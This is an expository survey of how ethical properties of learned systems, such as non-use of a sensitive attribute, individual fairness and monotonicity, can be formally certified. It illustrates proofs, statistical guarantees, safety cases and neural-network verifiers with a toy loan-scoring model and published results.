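# Which Ethical Properties of Learned Systems Can Be Formally Certified

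## What certifying an ethical property means

A learned system is a program that gets its behaviour from data. Engineers choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure sets those numbers so that the program's outputs fit a set of examples. The parameters usually stay fixed after training, and people try to certify this fixed model. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, employers use them to sort job applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. Besides accuracy, the people affected want a system to treat like cases alike, never count a merit against anyone, ignore attributes such as sex, and limit the harm it does. Certifying an ethical property means giving somebody else good grounds to believe that the system has it.

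Societies already certify many people and products that could cause harm, such as surgeons, drivers and chainsaws (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, 2017). A licence or a standard lets strangers rely on them without examining each one. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes process-based certification, which accepts a product because its makers followed a prescribed course of development, from property-based certification, which accepts it because they showed that the product itself has certain properties. Most industrial standards are process-based, including the first international standard for certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment, which EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, lists as still under development in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Ethical demands on a learned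 system mostly call for property-based certification, because even a flawless development process does not show whether, for example, a rejected applicant's sex affected the decision.

### From a wish to a formula

A desideratum is something people want from a system for ethical reasons, stated in ordinary words. A specification is a precise mathematical or logical statement meant to capture the desideratum. A certificate is whatever the maker provides to show that the specification holds.

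The first step in certifying a property is to state it mathematically, and for some properties this is too hard. To prove that an image classifier recognises dogs, somebody would have to define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a dog, and Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who could do that would probably not need the classifier. Other properties are easy to formalise. Bollig's example is that a loan decision should not depend on gender or ethnicity, which means that whenever two applicants agree on every other feature, the decision must be the same.

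A toy loan model, small enough to check by hand, makes this concrete. It takes an applicant's income x and debt d, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sex a, coded as 0 or 1. Its score is

ReLU(x − d) − ReLU(d + 0.1a − 0.5),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The model approves the loan if the score is 0.2 or more. ReLU is a standard building block of neural networks, which are learned systems made of many layers of such simple units. The first term rewards income in excess of debt. The second takes points off once debt passes 0.5, or 0.4 for applicants with a = 1. Someone with income 0.8 and debt 0.3 scores 0.5 and gets the loan, whatever their sex.

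Four desiderata for this model, in words:

- Consistency: two applicants with nearly the same income and debt receive nearly the same score. Fairness researchers call this individual fairness.
- Monotonicity: a higher income, with debt and sex held fixed, never lowers the score, and a higher debt never raises it.
- Non-use: changing a, with income and debt held fixed, never changes the decision.
- Bounded harm: of the applicants the model approves, no more than a stated share, say 5 in 100, later default.

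Small changes in a property's wording can determine whether any useful model can satisfy it. If consistency required nearly identical applicants to receive the same decision, rather than nearly the same score, no useful model could comply. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) points out that some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to the line between two outcomes. If the cutoff is 0.2, an applicant who scores just over it will get a different decision from a nearly identical applicant who scores just under it.

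Bounded harm also differs from the other properties in that studying the formula alone cannot establish it, because the formula contains nothing about who repays. Establishing the bound requires data on borrowers or a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.

### Properties that need two runs

"The score never exceeds 1" is a one-run property because a single applicant with a higher score would refute it. Consistency, monotonicity and non-use are two-run properties, which compare the outputs on two inputs. For an applicant with income 0.95 and debt 0.6, the score is 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25 when a = 0, and the model approves. When a = 1, the score is 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.15, and the model refuses. Neither decision refutes non-use by itself, but the two together do.

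Computer scientists call properties of this sort hyperproperties. The standard way to check one, which *CertiFair* (2022) describes for individual fairness, is to join two copies of the network into one larger "product" network and then ask an ordinary one-run question about the product. For non-use, both copies of the loan model receive the same x and d, one receives a = 0 and the other a = 1, and the question is whether their decisions can ever differ. Existing tools can be applied to this question, but they have to analyze a network twice as large.

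Athavale and colleagues also distinguish local claims, which cover the neighbourhood of one input, such as an applicant's file, from global claims, which cover all pairs of inputs. A guarantee for all applicants has to be global, because a local check on one file doesn't establish the property for the next.

### Three kinds of certificate

A proof shows that a specification holds for every input in a stated set. In the loan model, if debt is at most 0.4, then d + 0.1a − 0.5 is zero or negative for either value of a, so the second ReLU is 0 and a drops out of the score. Non-use therefore holds for all of the infinitely many possible applicants with debt up to 0.4. The proof assumes that the bank runs exactly this formula, and it does not cover debts above 0.4, where the property can fail. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the general claim as D, M ⊨ P, meaning that given assumptions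 D about the data, the model M satisfies the property P. The assumptions, the model and the property all need checking. Drechsler and Plump (2026) stress in *Formal Raising* that a proof holds relative to a chosen specification and a model of the world, and should not be confused with a proof of "the correct ethics."

A statistical guarantee bounds a rate or an average with a stated confidence, which depends on how the sample was drawn. If applicants were spread evenly over all incomes and debts, flipping the value of a would change the loan model's decision for 1.75 per cent of them. A bank that did not know this figure could draw applicants at random, run each through the model twice, once with each value of a, and use the number of changed decisions to calculate an upper limit on the rate for the whole population. With a large enough sample, it could truthfully certify that the rate is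 below 2 per cent, even though the model violates non-use.

Whether that is good enough depends on the requirement, and the figure depends on who applies. Among applicants with incomes near 0.85 and debts near 0.55, flipping *a* changes almost every decision. The guarantee therefore assumes that the sample was random and that future applicants resemble past ones. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) derive such bounds for fairness in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*. Testing alone is weaker. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) calls it crucial for critical systems but says it does not give a formal guarantee. If no one knows how the tests were chosen, passing a thousand of them puts no limit on the failure rate elsewhere.

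The remaining kind is the structured argument, which engineers call a safety case. It documents the reasoning and evidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use. For the loan model, it might combine the proof for debts up to 0.4, a sampled rate for higher debts, a rule that sends the higher-debt cases to a loan officer, and records showing that officers do overturn bad refusals. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes the reasoning in a safety case as a mixture of deduction, statistics, analogy and inference to the best explanation. Such an argument can support claims that no formula expresses, but whether its premises are true and no link is missing are matters of judgement. The same paper gives the example that a system without external network access cannot leak data. The inference is valid, but it supports the conclusion only if the system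 really lacks that access.

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) argues against ranking the three on a single scale, because a proof of a narrow specification is not stronger than a statistical guarantee about a broad one. The loan model supports this argument, since the proof guarantees nothing for an applicant with a debt of 0.6, while the sampled rate at least describes a population that includes her.

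### Checking a finished model, or building the property in

For any network of realistic size, a program called a verifier does the proving. It tries to prove that the model meets a specification or to find an input that violates it, typically by dividing the possible inputs into parts and bounding the network's output on each part. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it always reaches a verdict.

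Soundness and completeness are independent. A program that answers "certified" to everything is complete, and one that answers "unknown" to everything is sound, but both are worthless. Real verifiers that give up completeness do so for speed. They reason with rough bounds, which are sometimes too rough to confirm a property that holds. Unsoundness is the more serious fault for somebody relying on the certificate, but, as *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* notes, a sound verifier may still reject most of what people submit to it.

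The alternative to checking a finished model is to design it so that the property cannot fail. If the term 0.1a is deleted from the loan formula, non-use holds whatever values training gives to the other numbers, and anybody can confirm it by reading the formula. Wing calls this approach "correct-by-construction". *SMiLE* (2025) gives a way to provably enforce monotonicity, robustness and fairness in a neural network, and *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) obtains certified individual fairness through training. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, considers design the reasonable response for monotonicity, because it replaces a computationally demanding search with a feature of the network's structure. However, a regulator who receives a finished model can only check it afterwards.

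### The right system and the right specification

Everything so far concerns verification, which means checking whether the system meets its specification. Validation is the separate task of determining whether that specification captures what people wanted.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, report a case in which following a specified ethical rule led to the wrong behavior. The system controlled a smart home where a fire had broken out in the dark. Its developers used the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology that, among other conditions, forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. They gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity. People could see to leave only if the lights were on, so a slightly bad consequence became the means to a good one.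 The rule forbade this, and the system would not evacuate the house.

The program had applied the doctrine correctly, but the developers had described the situation wrongly. Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved that description without noticing the mistake, and the developers could not at first agree on how to fix it. A concrete scenario with an obvious right answer exposed the error: if there is a fire, the house must be evacuated. Testing such scenarios is useful, but it covers only the ones somebody thinks of.

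The loan model raises the same difficulty. After the designer deletes the term 0.1a, the model trivially passes verification of non-use. But debt may be a proxy for sex, meaning that it carries information about sex, and the people who asked for a sex-blind decision may then feel that they did not get one. A specification can also demand too much. Wurm calls exact non-use the wrong specification for a trained model, because a network will often fail it by a margin too small to matter. Practitioners want the output not to depend appreciably on the attribute. A verifier cannot determine whether a specification matches what people want, because what they want is expressed in ordinary language.

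### What "in principle" can mean

Claims that a property is certifiable "in principle" run together three separate things.

The weakest requirement for certifying a property is that someone can state it formally. This is possible for "does not use a given input" but not for "recognises dogs". Wing acknowledges that some properties people want of AI systems, such as transparency and ethics, may never be formalised.

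A stronger claim is that a procedure could decide the property, meaning that it would always stop with the right answer for any system of a given type. Bollig proves this for ReLU neural networks and every property expressible with sums, comparisons, logical connectives and the phrases "for all" and "there exists". That covers non-use, monotonicity and consistency, provided the specification's measure of similarity is simple enough. For some richer types of system, no such procedure exists. Anyone can write down a bound on harm, but no procedure can decide from the model's parameters alone whether the system stays within it.

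The strongest claim is that the procedure could finish in a practical amount of time on a network of useful size. Wurm shows that deciding non-use or monotonicity for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, so no procedure can settle every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. This result concerns the worst cases, and trained networks may be easier to verify. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) reports that researchers in 2017 found global robustness (the demand that small changes to any input leave the output class unchanged) infeasible to verify with the tools they had, and that later methods made global checks feasible. A property that is infeasible to verify now may therefore become feasible with better tools, unless a theorem shows that no procedure exists.

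### Five views

Researchers disagree about which of these certificates ethical properties require. Advocates of proof argue that consistency, monotonicity and non-use are statements about a fixed formula, and that only a claim about every input protects every person. Advocates of statistical guarantees reply that the properties people care about most, such as error rates across groups, are frequencies in a population, and that bounding them requires data. A third group wants to prove bounds on harm relative to an explicit model of the world, because harm happens outside the system. Defenders of safety cases think that no single theorem or bound covers a system in use, so the certificate has to be a reasoned argument that others can challenge. Some critics argue that formal properties, however well established, fail to capture what is ethically required.

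## The case for proof: consistency and non-use of an attribute

Advocates of proof point out that a trained network is a fixed formula, so whether its decision ever depends on sex is a mathematical question. Answering it doesn't require assuming that future applicants will resemble past ones. They add that a ban on using sex is a promise to each applicant, which is broken for a woman refused because of her sex even if the model ignores sex for 98 per cent of applicants.

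Looking for a proof is useful even when the property is false, because some pair of inputs then refutes it, and anyone who can run the model can check that pair in seconds. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) cites a software developer who said that a hundred concrete examples of a problem would make it much easier to persuade colleagues to fix it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) distinguishes auditing, which searches for such a pair, from verification, which aims to show that a stated domain contains none.

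### Two formulas over pairs of inputs

Write z for an applicant's income and debt together, a for sex, f(z, a) for the loan model's score and h(z, a) for its decision. Let Z be the set of all incomes and debts between 0 and 1. Non-use is the statement

for all z in Z and all a, a′: h(z, a) = h(z, a′).

Consistency needs two tolerances, ε for how close two applicants are and δ for how far apart their scores may be:

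for all z, z′ in Z and all a: if ‖z − z′‖ ≤ ε, then |f(z, a) − f(z′, a)| ≤ δ.

Here ‖z − z′‖ is the larger of the gap in income and the gap in debt, although people can reasonably disagree about what makes two applicants similar. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who proposed individual fairness in 2012, used a stronger condition, under which the gap in scores may never exceed a constant L times the gap between the applicants. Vidal and Ferry describe the version with ε and δ as a common relaxation of this condition.

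The loan model satisfies Dwork's condition with L = 3. If two applicants of the same sex differ by at most ε in income and in debt, then x − d differs by at most 2ε, and d + 0.1a − 0.5 differs by at most ε. A ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so the scores differ by at most 3ε. For example, if the applicants' incomes and debts each differ by at most 0.01, their scores differ by at most 0.03. This holds for every such pair, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

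Fixing z at one person's file turns either formula into a local claim. Checking local non-use takes only two runs of the model, one with each value of a. But evidence from known files can be a poor guide to the global claim, as *CertiFair* shows with the Adult Census data, about 32,000 American records from which a network predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. One network had no counterexample to consistency near its training examples. When the tool searched all pairs, dividing the input space by categories such as occupation and marital status, it could certify only 66 per cent of the combinations.

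Many verification papers combine the two properties. They require the decision to stay the same when the sensitive attribute changes and the other inputs vary slightly, whereas the formula above requires only a similar score. For continuous inputs, the cutoff makes the same-decision requirement too strict, and this affects applicants far from the cutoff too. If a series of steps smaller than ε leads from a refused applicant to an approved one, the decision changes at some step, so a model can pass only by giving the same decision to all applicants connected by such steps.

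Athavale and colleagues criticise earlier tools for this and require agreement only where the network is confident. If two inputs are similar, and the network assigns its chosen class for one of them a probability above a threshold κ, then both inputs must receive the same class. Their tool can also search for the lowest κ at which a given network satisfies this condition.

### A verifier at work on the loan model

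To check non-use, a verifier starts from the joined network, in which one copy of the model receives a = 0 and the other receives a = 1. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* gives a general way to build this joined network from ordinary network parts. A small fixed network at the front generates the pair of inputs, and another at the back outputs a number that is negative exactly when the pair violates the property. An existing verifier can then treat the assembly as a single network.

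The verifier searches for a violation, meaning an x and a d for which one copy scores at least 0.2 and the other scores below 0.2.

The ReLUs are the only obstacle. Each one is either off, with output 0, or on, with its output equal to its input. Once the verifier has fixed which are on, both scores are linear formulas, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can determine whether the decisions ever differ. The joined loan model has four ReLUs and so 16 on/off combinations, of which only six can occur. Four branches cover them:

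| Branch | Score if a = 0 | Score if a = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ d | 0 or less | 0 or less | Both refused: proved |
| x > d, d ≤ 0.4 | x − d | x − d | Scores identical: proved |
| x > d, 0.4 < d ≤ 0.5 | x − d | x − 2d + 0.4 | Violation at x = 0.68, d = 0.45 (scores 0.23 and 0.18) |
| x > d, d > 0.5 | x − 2d + 0.5 | x − 2d + 0.4 | Violation at x = 1, d = 0.64 (scores 0.22 and 0.12) |

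Either violation refutes non-use for the model as a whole. If the bank asks only about applicants with debts up to 0.4, the last two branches no longer apply and the verifier can prove non-use for that group. Biswas and Rajan call this kind of restricted claim "targeted fairness".

Checking every branch works for four ReLUs, but each additional ReLU can double the number of branches, so 100 could produce 2¹⁰⁰. Practical verifiers try to settle many branches at once by propagating bounds. They start from the range of each input and calculate, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each unit's value. If debt ranges from 0 to 1, then in the copy with a = 1 the second ReLU receives d − 0.4, which lies between −0.4 and 0.6, so its output must lie between 0 and 0.6.

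These ranges are safe but often too wide. A tighter method, which the verifier in *CertiFair* uses, encloses the bent graph of the ReLU in a triangle. For an input t between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ t and y ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

For the ReLU just described, the last condition becomes y ≤ 0.6d. At a debt of 0.4 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.24. Errors also arise when a method doesn't track how units depend on one another. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two hidden units that can each reach 14 but never at the same time. Plain interval arithmetic treats the units as independent, so it gives a lower bound of −1.8 for the network's output, when the true minimum is −0.6.

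If the bounds are too wide to show whether the property holds, the verifier splits the problem. It may handle one ReLU's on and off cases separately, or cut an input's range in half, and then bound each part again, usually more tightly. This procedure, called branch and bound, ends when every part has a proof or some part contains a real violation. Wide bounds can also produce false violations, so the verifier runs each candidate violation through the actual network before reporting it.

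### Tracking the difference between the copies

Two-run properties create a further difficulty for bound propagation. Non-use holds for the loan model with debts up to 0.4. In each copy, the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second ReLU is off, so each score lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting one range from the other ignores the fact that both copies received the same income and debt, so it shows only that the difference lies between −1 and 1.

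Splitting the inputs more finely does not solve this. Some pieces, however small, contain part of the line x − d = 0.2, where approvals begin. Such a piece contains both approved and refused applicants, so separate bounds on the two copies cannot show that each applicant gets the same decision from both.

The solution is to bound the difference directly. For any two inputs t and t′, the difference ReLU(t) − ReLU(t′) lies between 0 and t − t′. In the loan model, the first ReLU receives x − d in both copies and the second is off in both, so each ReLU's outputs differ by 0. The scores are therefore identical, and the verifier proves non-use for debts up to 0.4 without splitting anything.

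*ReluDiff* (2020) developed this approach for a related problem, comparing two similar networks on the same input. *NeuroDiff* (2020) tightened the bounds by keeping them as formulas in the inputs where *ReluDiff* had reduced them to numbers. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to two runs of one network. Its verifier tracks the difference at every unit and splits on whether that difference is positive or negative. It solved more of the 817 test problems, in less time, than methods that split the units of each copy separately, though its results can still be inconclusive. The problems concerned aircraft collision avoidance and image recognition, but the property tested, global robustness, has the same form as consistency.

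Tracking the difference also helps with the whole loan model, where exact non-use fails. The inputs to the second ReLU always differ by 0.1 between the copies, so changing the attribute a moves the score by at most 0.1. Anyone who scores 0.3 or more, or less than 0.1, is therefore guaranteed the same decision whatever their sex. Only applicants near the cutoff lack this guarantee, and the definition by Athavale and colleagues allows this kind of exception.

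### What verifiers found in trained networks

Biswas and Rajan collected 25 small networks, most of them from Kaggle, where data scientists share their work. The networks predicted income, credit risk or whether a bank's customers would respond to marketing. A general-purpose logic solver, given the two-copy formula and 30 hours per network, returned an answer for only one of them.

Their own tool first divides the input space into boxes. Within a small box, many ReLUs are always off, and the tool can delete these without changing any decision there. In the loan model, it could delete the second ReLU for debts up to 0.4. With 30 minutes per network, the tool found violations of non-use in 19 networks and left six undecided. It proved none of the 25 fair over its whole domain, but in one credit network it proved non-use in 199 of 201 boxes and found a violation in each of the other two.

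When a box took too long, the tool also deleted ReLUs that had merely stayed off in 1,000 simulated cases and looked unimportant. Deleting them can change the network's decisions, so the resulting proof covers only the pruned network. Biswas and Rajan therefore propose deploying the pruned network instead of the original.

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) measures how much of a network's domain satisfies non-use. The tool bounds the outputs of the two copies separately on a box of inputs. If the bounds show that both copies approve everybody in the box, or that both refuse everybody, the box is fair. If one copy approves everybody and the other refuses everybody, the model treats everybody in the box unfairly. Otherwise the tool cuts the box in half and tries again. In the paper's example, a hiring network considers an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and 0 to 5 years of experience,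 which makes 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. Bounds over all 30 pairs are inconclusive, but separating the interview scores of 4 and 5 settles 12 of them, because the network gives all of those applicants a positive result.

They tested 32 networks, including the 25 from the earlier study, and found violations in every one. The share of the domain that they could certify ranged from 19 to 99.8 per cent. For seven networks that predicted reoffending, the tool classified the entire domain, proving 97 to 98 per cent of it fair and the rest unfair.

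The network that predicted credit risk is good evidence for the advocates of proof. The tool certified 99.8 per cent of its domain and found nine violations, while the earlier tool had found none in half an hour. Violations could occupy at most the remaining 0.2 per cent, so a thousand random tests would find at most two on average. A tester could easily have found none and wrongly concluded that the network ignored the attribute.

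Researchers have asked a similar question about classifiers made of many decision trees. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) divide the input space into regions and count those where a small change to chosen features can alter the output.

However, the share of the input space that a tool certifies may differ from the share of real people it covers. One of the credit networks had a domain of more than 435 trillion possible applicants, while its dataset described 1,000 real ones. Most of the possible applicants will never exist, and the real ones may be concentrated in the part that the tool could not certify. Kim and colleagues count every part of the domain equally in their experiments, though they note that the method could use a realistic population instead. A proof that covers the whole domain holds for every possible applicant, but the value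 of a certificate that covers only 99 per cent of it depends on who applies.

### What an uncertified case means

Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, report their results per record. They used two small networks trained on the Adult Census data, one with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units and the other with a single hidden layer of 50. When only the sensitive attribute changed, their verifier certified 89 per cent of cases for the first network and 87 per cent for the second. They call this property counterfactual fairness, although the causal idea of that name also takes account of how the attribute affects a person's other characteristics. When the other numerical inputs could also vary, the certified share fell:

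| Variation allowed in other inputs | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 87% |
| 0.01 | 87% | 86% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 71% |
| 0.10 | 22% | 27% |

An uncertified case may be a violation or a case the verifier failed to settle. VeriVITAL's documentation for its fairness tool, *Fairness Verification (FairNNV)*, lists three verdicts: fair, not fair and unknown. The percentages count only the fair verdicts. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) describes a method that searches the joined network one on/off pattern at a time. If the search runs out of time without finding a violation, that result is also inconclusive.

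A verifier adds little in the first row of the table. If an attribute has only two values and nothing else changes, running the network once with each value shows whether the attribute affects the output for a given record. A verifier becomes necessary when other inputs can vary as well, because there are then infinitely many possible inputs to check for each record.

The fall to 22 and 27 per cent also does not show that the networks discriminate more than the first row suggests. Suppose a loan applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.3 scores 0.3 and gets the loan whatever their sex. If income and debt can each vary by 0.1, the range includes an applicant with income 0.5 and debt 0.4, who scores 0.1 and is refused. The case then fails the test even though sex has no effect anywhere in that range. Any applicant close enough to the cutoff fails in the same way, so more applicants fail as the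 range widens.

VeriVITAL also reports results for adversarial debiasing, a training method that tries to make the sensitive attribute hard to guess from a network's outputs. Debiased networks did better on statistical comparisons between groups, but, surprisingly, the verifier generally certified fewer cases for them than for the originals. VeriVITAL suggests that debiasing may correct the network's behaviour on observed data but not on other inputs. Another possible explanation is that improving group statistics can conflict with non-use, because a network can make approval rates more equal by using the sensitive attribute.

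### Training and repairing networks so that a proof exists

The violations in all 32 networks suggest that ordinary training rarely produces exact non-use, so several researchers have changed the training. *CertiFair* uses the joined network to compute an upper bound on how far the scores of two inputs can differ, and adds a penalty that pushes this bound down during training. On the Adult Census data, ordinary training produced a network with 84.55 per cent accuracy, and the verifier could certify non-use for 1.77 per cent of the combinations of categories. With the penalty, accuracy fell to 82.33 per cent and the certified share rose to 97.86 per cent.

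Accuracy fell more on data about law students, with a stricter property that also let numerical inputs vary slightly. It dropped from 87.60 to 79.92 per cent, while the certified share rose from 6.87 to only 51.87 per cent. The share of positive decisions also fell, from 21.51 to 9.10 per cent. This matters because a network that refuses everybody is perfectly consistent, so a penalty could improve consistency simply by making positive decisions rarer.

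On the Adult Census data, the certified share for the stricter property reached 100 per cent. By the earlier stepping argument, if no small change in a continuous input can alter the decision, no large change can either. Within each combination of categories, the network's decision therefore no longer depended on the numerical inputs that the property allowed to vary. The proof is correct, but few people who ask for similar treatment of similar cases want a person's working hours to have no effect on the decision.

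*Correct-By-Construction* instead relies on the fact that an inaccurate network is easy to verify. A network whose weights are all zero gives everyone the same output, so it does not use the sensitive attribute. Such a network can hardly learn, so the method starts from random weights close to zero and uses a verifier to confirm that this initial network is fair. Each training step then changes the weights in a way that provably preserves fairness, with the help of randomised response, which adds noise to people's sensitive attributes to conceal them. The finished network therefore needs no further verification.

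Someone who already has a trained network may prefer to repair it. Ma and colleagues start from inputs for which a network has shown bias. For each one, they bound the values that the network's earlier layers can produce across all similar inputs. They adjust those layers to bring the values closer together, then calculate a change to the final layer that guarantees the same decision throughout each set of similar inputs.

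The guarantee covers only the inputs in the repair set and those similar to them. The repair also improved fairness by an average of 95.93 per cent on the full datasets and 93.16 per cent over the whole input space, compared with 71.44 and 72.67 per cent for the best competing method. These figures measure how well the repair carried over to other cases, but they are not proofs, and a repaired network can still violate non-use for somebody the guarantee does not cover.

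### Deleting the input

Deleting the attribute is a far simpler way to guarantee non-use than any of this, and it works for a model of any type or size. The decision then depends only on z, so h(z, a) = h(z, a′). *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* gives this as a reason to consider the property too simple a criterion of fairness, since proxies for the attribute remain.

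Conversely, if a model satisfies non-use for every possible input, entering a = 0 for everyone would leave all its decisions unchanged. The owner of a model with a complete proof of non-use could therefore have withheld the attribute at decision time.

Verification is still useful. Setting a = 0 for everyone in a model that uses the attribute changes some of its decisions and may make it less accurate, so the model's owner may first want to know which applicants the attribute affects. An outside examiner may also receive a finished model that takes the attribute as an input and have no power to redesign it. Deleting sex from the inputs also does not ensure consistency. A network that never receives it can still give two nearly identical applicants very different scores, and ruling that out requires a bound over all pairs of applicants.

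## The case for proof: monotonicity, checked or built in

Non-use requires that an attribute make no difference, but people often want merits and hardships to count in one direction only. A better exam result, for example, should never hurt an applicant, and a school should never lose funding for being poor. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, proposed building such duties into models as monotonicity constraints. Their two main examples are "do not penalize good attributes" and "favor the less fortunate". They call the approach deontological because it sets rules for how a model may treat each person, whereas most fairness measures compare outcomes between groups.

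Write m for the input in question, r for all the other inputs and f for the score. Monotonicity is the statement

for all r and all m ≤ m′: f(r, m) ≤ f(r, m′).

Unlike consistency, monotonicity still holds when a cutoff turns scores into decisions, because if a higher m never lowers the score, it never turns an approval into a refusal. But the formula expresses "do not penalize" better than "favor", because a model that ignores m also satisfies it. Such a model is the special case in which the reverse inequality holds too.

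Ordinary training can easily break the rule. Wang and Gupta trained a small neural network on the records of 19,064 law students. The network used college grades and scores on the LSAT, the law-school admission test, to predict whether a student would pass the bar exam. For students with an LSAT score of 15, it gave a higher score to a grade average of 2.7 than to one of 3.5. The training set was large for a model with two inputs, but some combinations of grades and LSAT scores were rare, and the network probably fitted noise there. Accurate records can cause the same fault. If one large university gave every student a 2.7, that grade would partly indicate which university a student had attended.

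A model constrained to be monotone in both inputs classified 94.97 per cent of the test cases correctly, compared with 94.89 per cent for the network. This is weak evidence that the constraint does not reduce accuracy, because 94.86 per cent of the students in the data passed, so predicting a pass for everybody would have done about as well as either model.

### Building monotonicity in

The constrained law-school model is additive, meaning it has one curve for each input and adds up their heights. Each curve consists of straight lines between 20 points. If training keeps the heights of those points in ascending order, the curve never falls, so raising that input alone never lowers the total.

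In an additive model, the effect of one input cannot depend on another. A lattice, described in *Global Optimization Networks* (Zhao, Louidor and colleagues, 2022), allows such dependence. It is a look-up table that stores an output for every point on a grid and interpolates between neighbouring points. If the stored outputs never fall along the grades axis, the function never falls as grades rise. But even with two grid points per input, a lattice with 20 inputs needs more than a million stored outputs, so engineers combine many small lattices that each use a few inputs.

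The signs of a neural network's weights, the numbers that multiply the signals passing between units, can guarantee monotonicity. A ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so a score cannot fall as an input rises if the weights along every path from that input to the output have a non-negative product. In the loan model, income has one path, with product 1. Debt has two, one through each ReLU, both with product −1. Anyone can therefore confirm from the formula that a higher income never lowers the score and a higher debt never raises it.

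Forbidding negative weights enforces monotonicity, but a ReLU network built this way can only curve upwards, so each extra year of experience would have to count for at least as much as the year before. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) proves that forbidding positive weights instead removes this restriction. With an even number of layers, the minus signs cancel along every path, and four layers are enough to approximate any monotone function. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has only negative weights, and it rises until x reaches 1 and then stays level. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) gives a similar proof for a design that combines monotone parts by taking maximums and minimums.

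Like non-use, monotonicity survives retraining when it is built into the design. It also makes other properties easier to check. For incomes from 0.6 to 0.7 and debts from 0.2 to 0.3, running the model on just the worst and best combinations gives the full range of loan scores, 0.3 to 0.5. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) uses the same idea to bound the outputs of larger networks with two runs, 256 times faster than CROWN, a standard bounding method.

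### Checking a finished network

Some monotone networks fail the sign test. The function 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) has a path with a negative product, yet it never falls. If 3 replaces the unwritten 1 in front of the second ReLU, it does fall:

| Range of x | ReLUs that are on | Slope of 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) | Slope of 2ReLU(x) − 3ReLU(x − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Neither | 0 | 0 |
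| 0 to 0.5 | First | 2 | 2 |
| Above 0.5 | Both | 1 | −1 |

The second function drops from 1 at x = 0.5 to 0.5 at x = 1.

Liu, Han and colleagues automated this reasoning in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020). Let z₁ be 1 if the first ReLU is on and 0 if it is off, and let z₂ do the same for the second. The slope of the first function is then 2z₁ − z₂. A solver looks for the lowest slope that any input can produce, using linear conditions that tie z₁ and z₂ to x. Without these conditions, it would find −1, with the first ReLU off and the second on. No input produces that combination, because the first is off only when x is at most 0 and the second is on only when x is at least 0.5. With the conditions, the lowest slope is 0, so the function is monotone. For the second function, the slope is 2z₁ − 3z₂, and the solver finds −1 at any x above 0.5.

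This kind of search is a mixed-integer linear program, because z₁ and z₂ must be whole numbers while x can take any value. Monotonicity compares two runs of the network, but the search needs only one copy of it because a slope is defined at a single input.

Checking inputs one at a time can miss violations of monotonicity. Liu and colleagues trained a network on COMPAS, a set of records used to predict reoffending. Increasing any of four inputs should only raise the network's score. For one person's record, changing any one of the four always moved the score in the right direction, but changing several at once moved it in the wrong direction.

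Their check took less than four seconds for networks with 100 hidden units, but they consider exact solutions impractical for around 1,000 on/off variables. For deeper networks, they check the layers in pairs. If every pair is monotone, so is the network, but the method rejects a monotone network in which one pair reverses the order of its inputs and the next reverses it back. They therefore penalise negative slopes in each pair during training and increase the penalty until the check succeeds. In one network they certified, 42,972 of 100,000 paths had negative products, so the sign test would have rejected it.

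*A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024) gives an algorithm for checking monotonicity in networks made of smooth units, whose slopes change gradually. The algorithm first calculates a limit L on how fast the network's slope can change. If the slope at a tested point is a positive number s, it stays positive within a distance s/L of that point. With a slope of 0.4 and L = 2, for example, one test covers everything within 0.2. The algorithm keeps adding test points until these regions fill the whole input space or it finds a point where the slope is too low.

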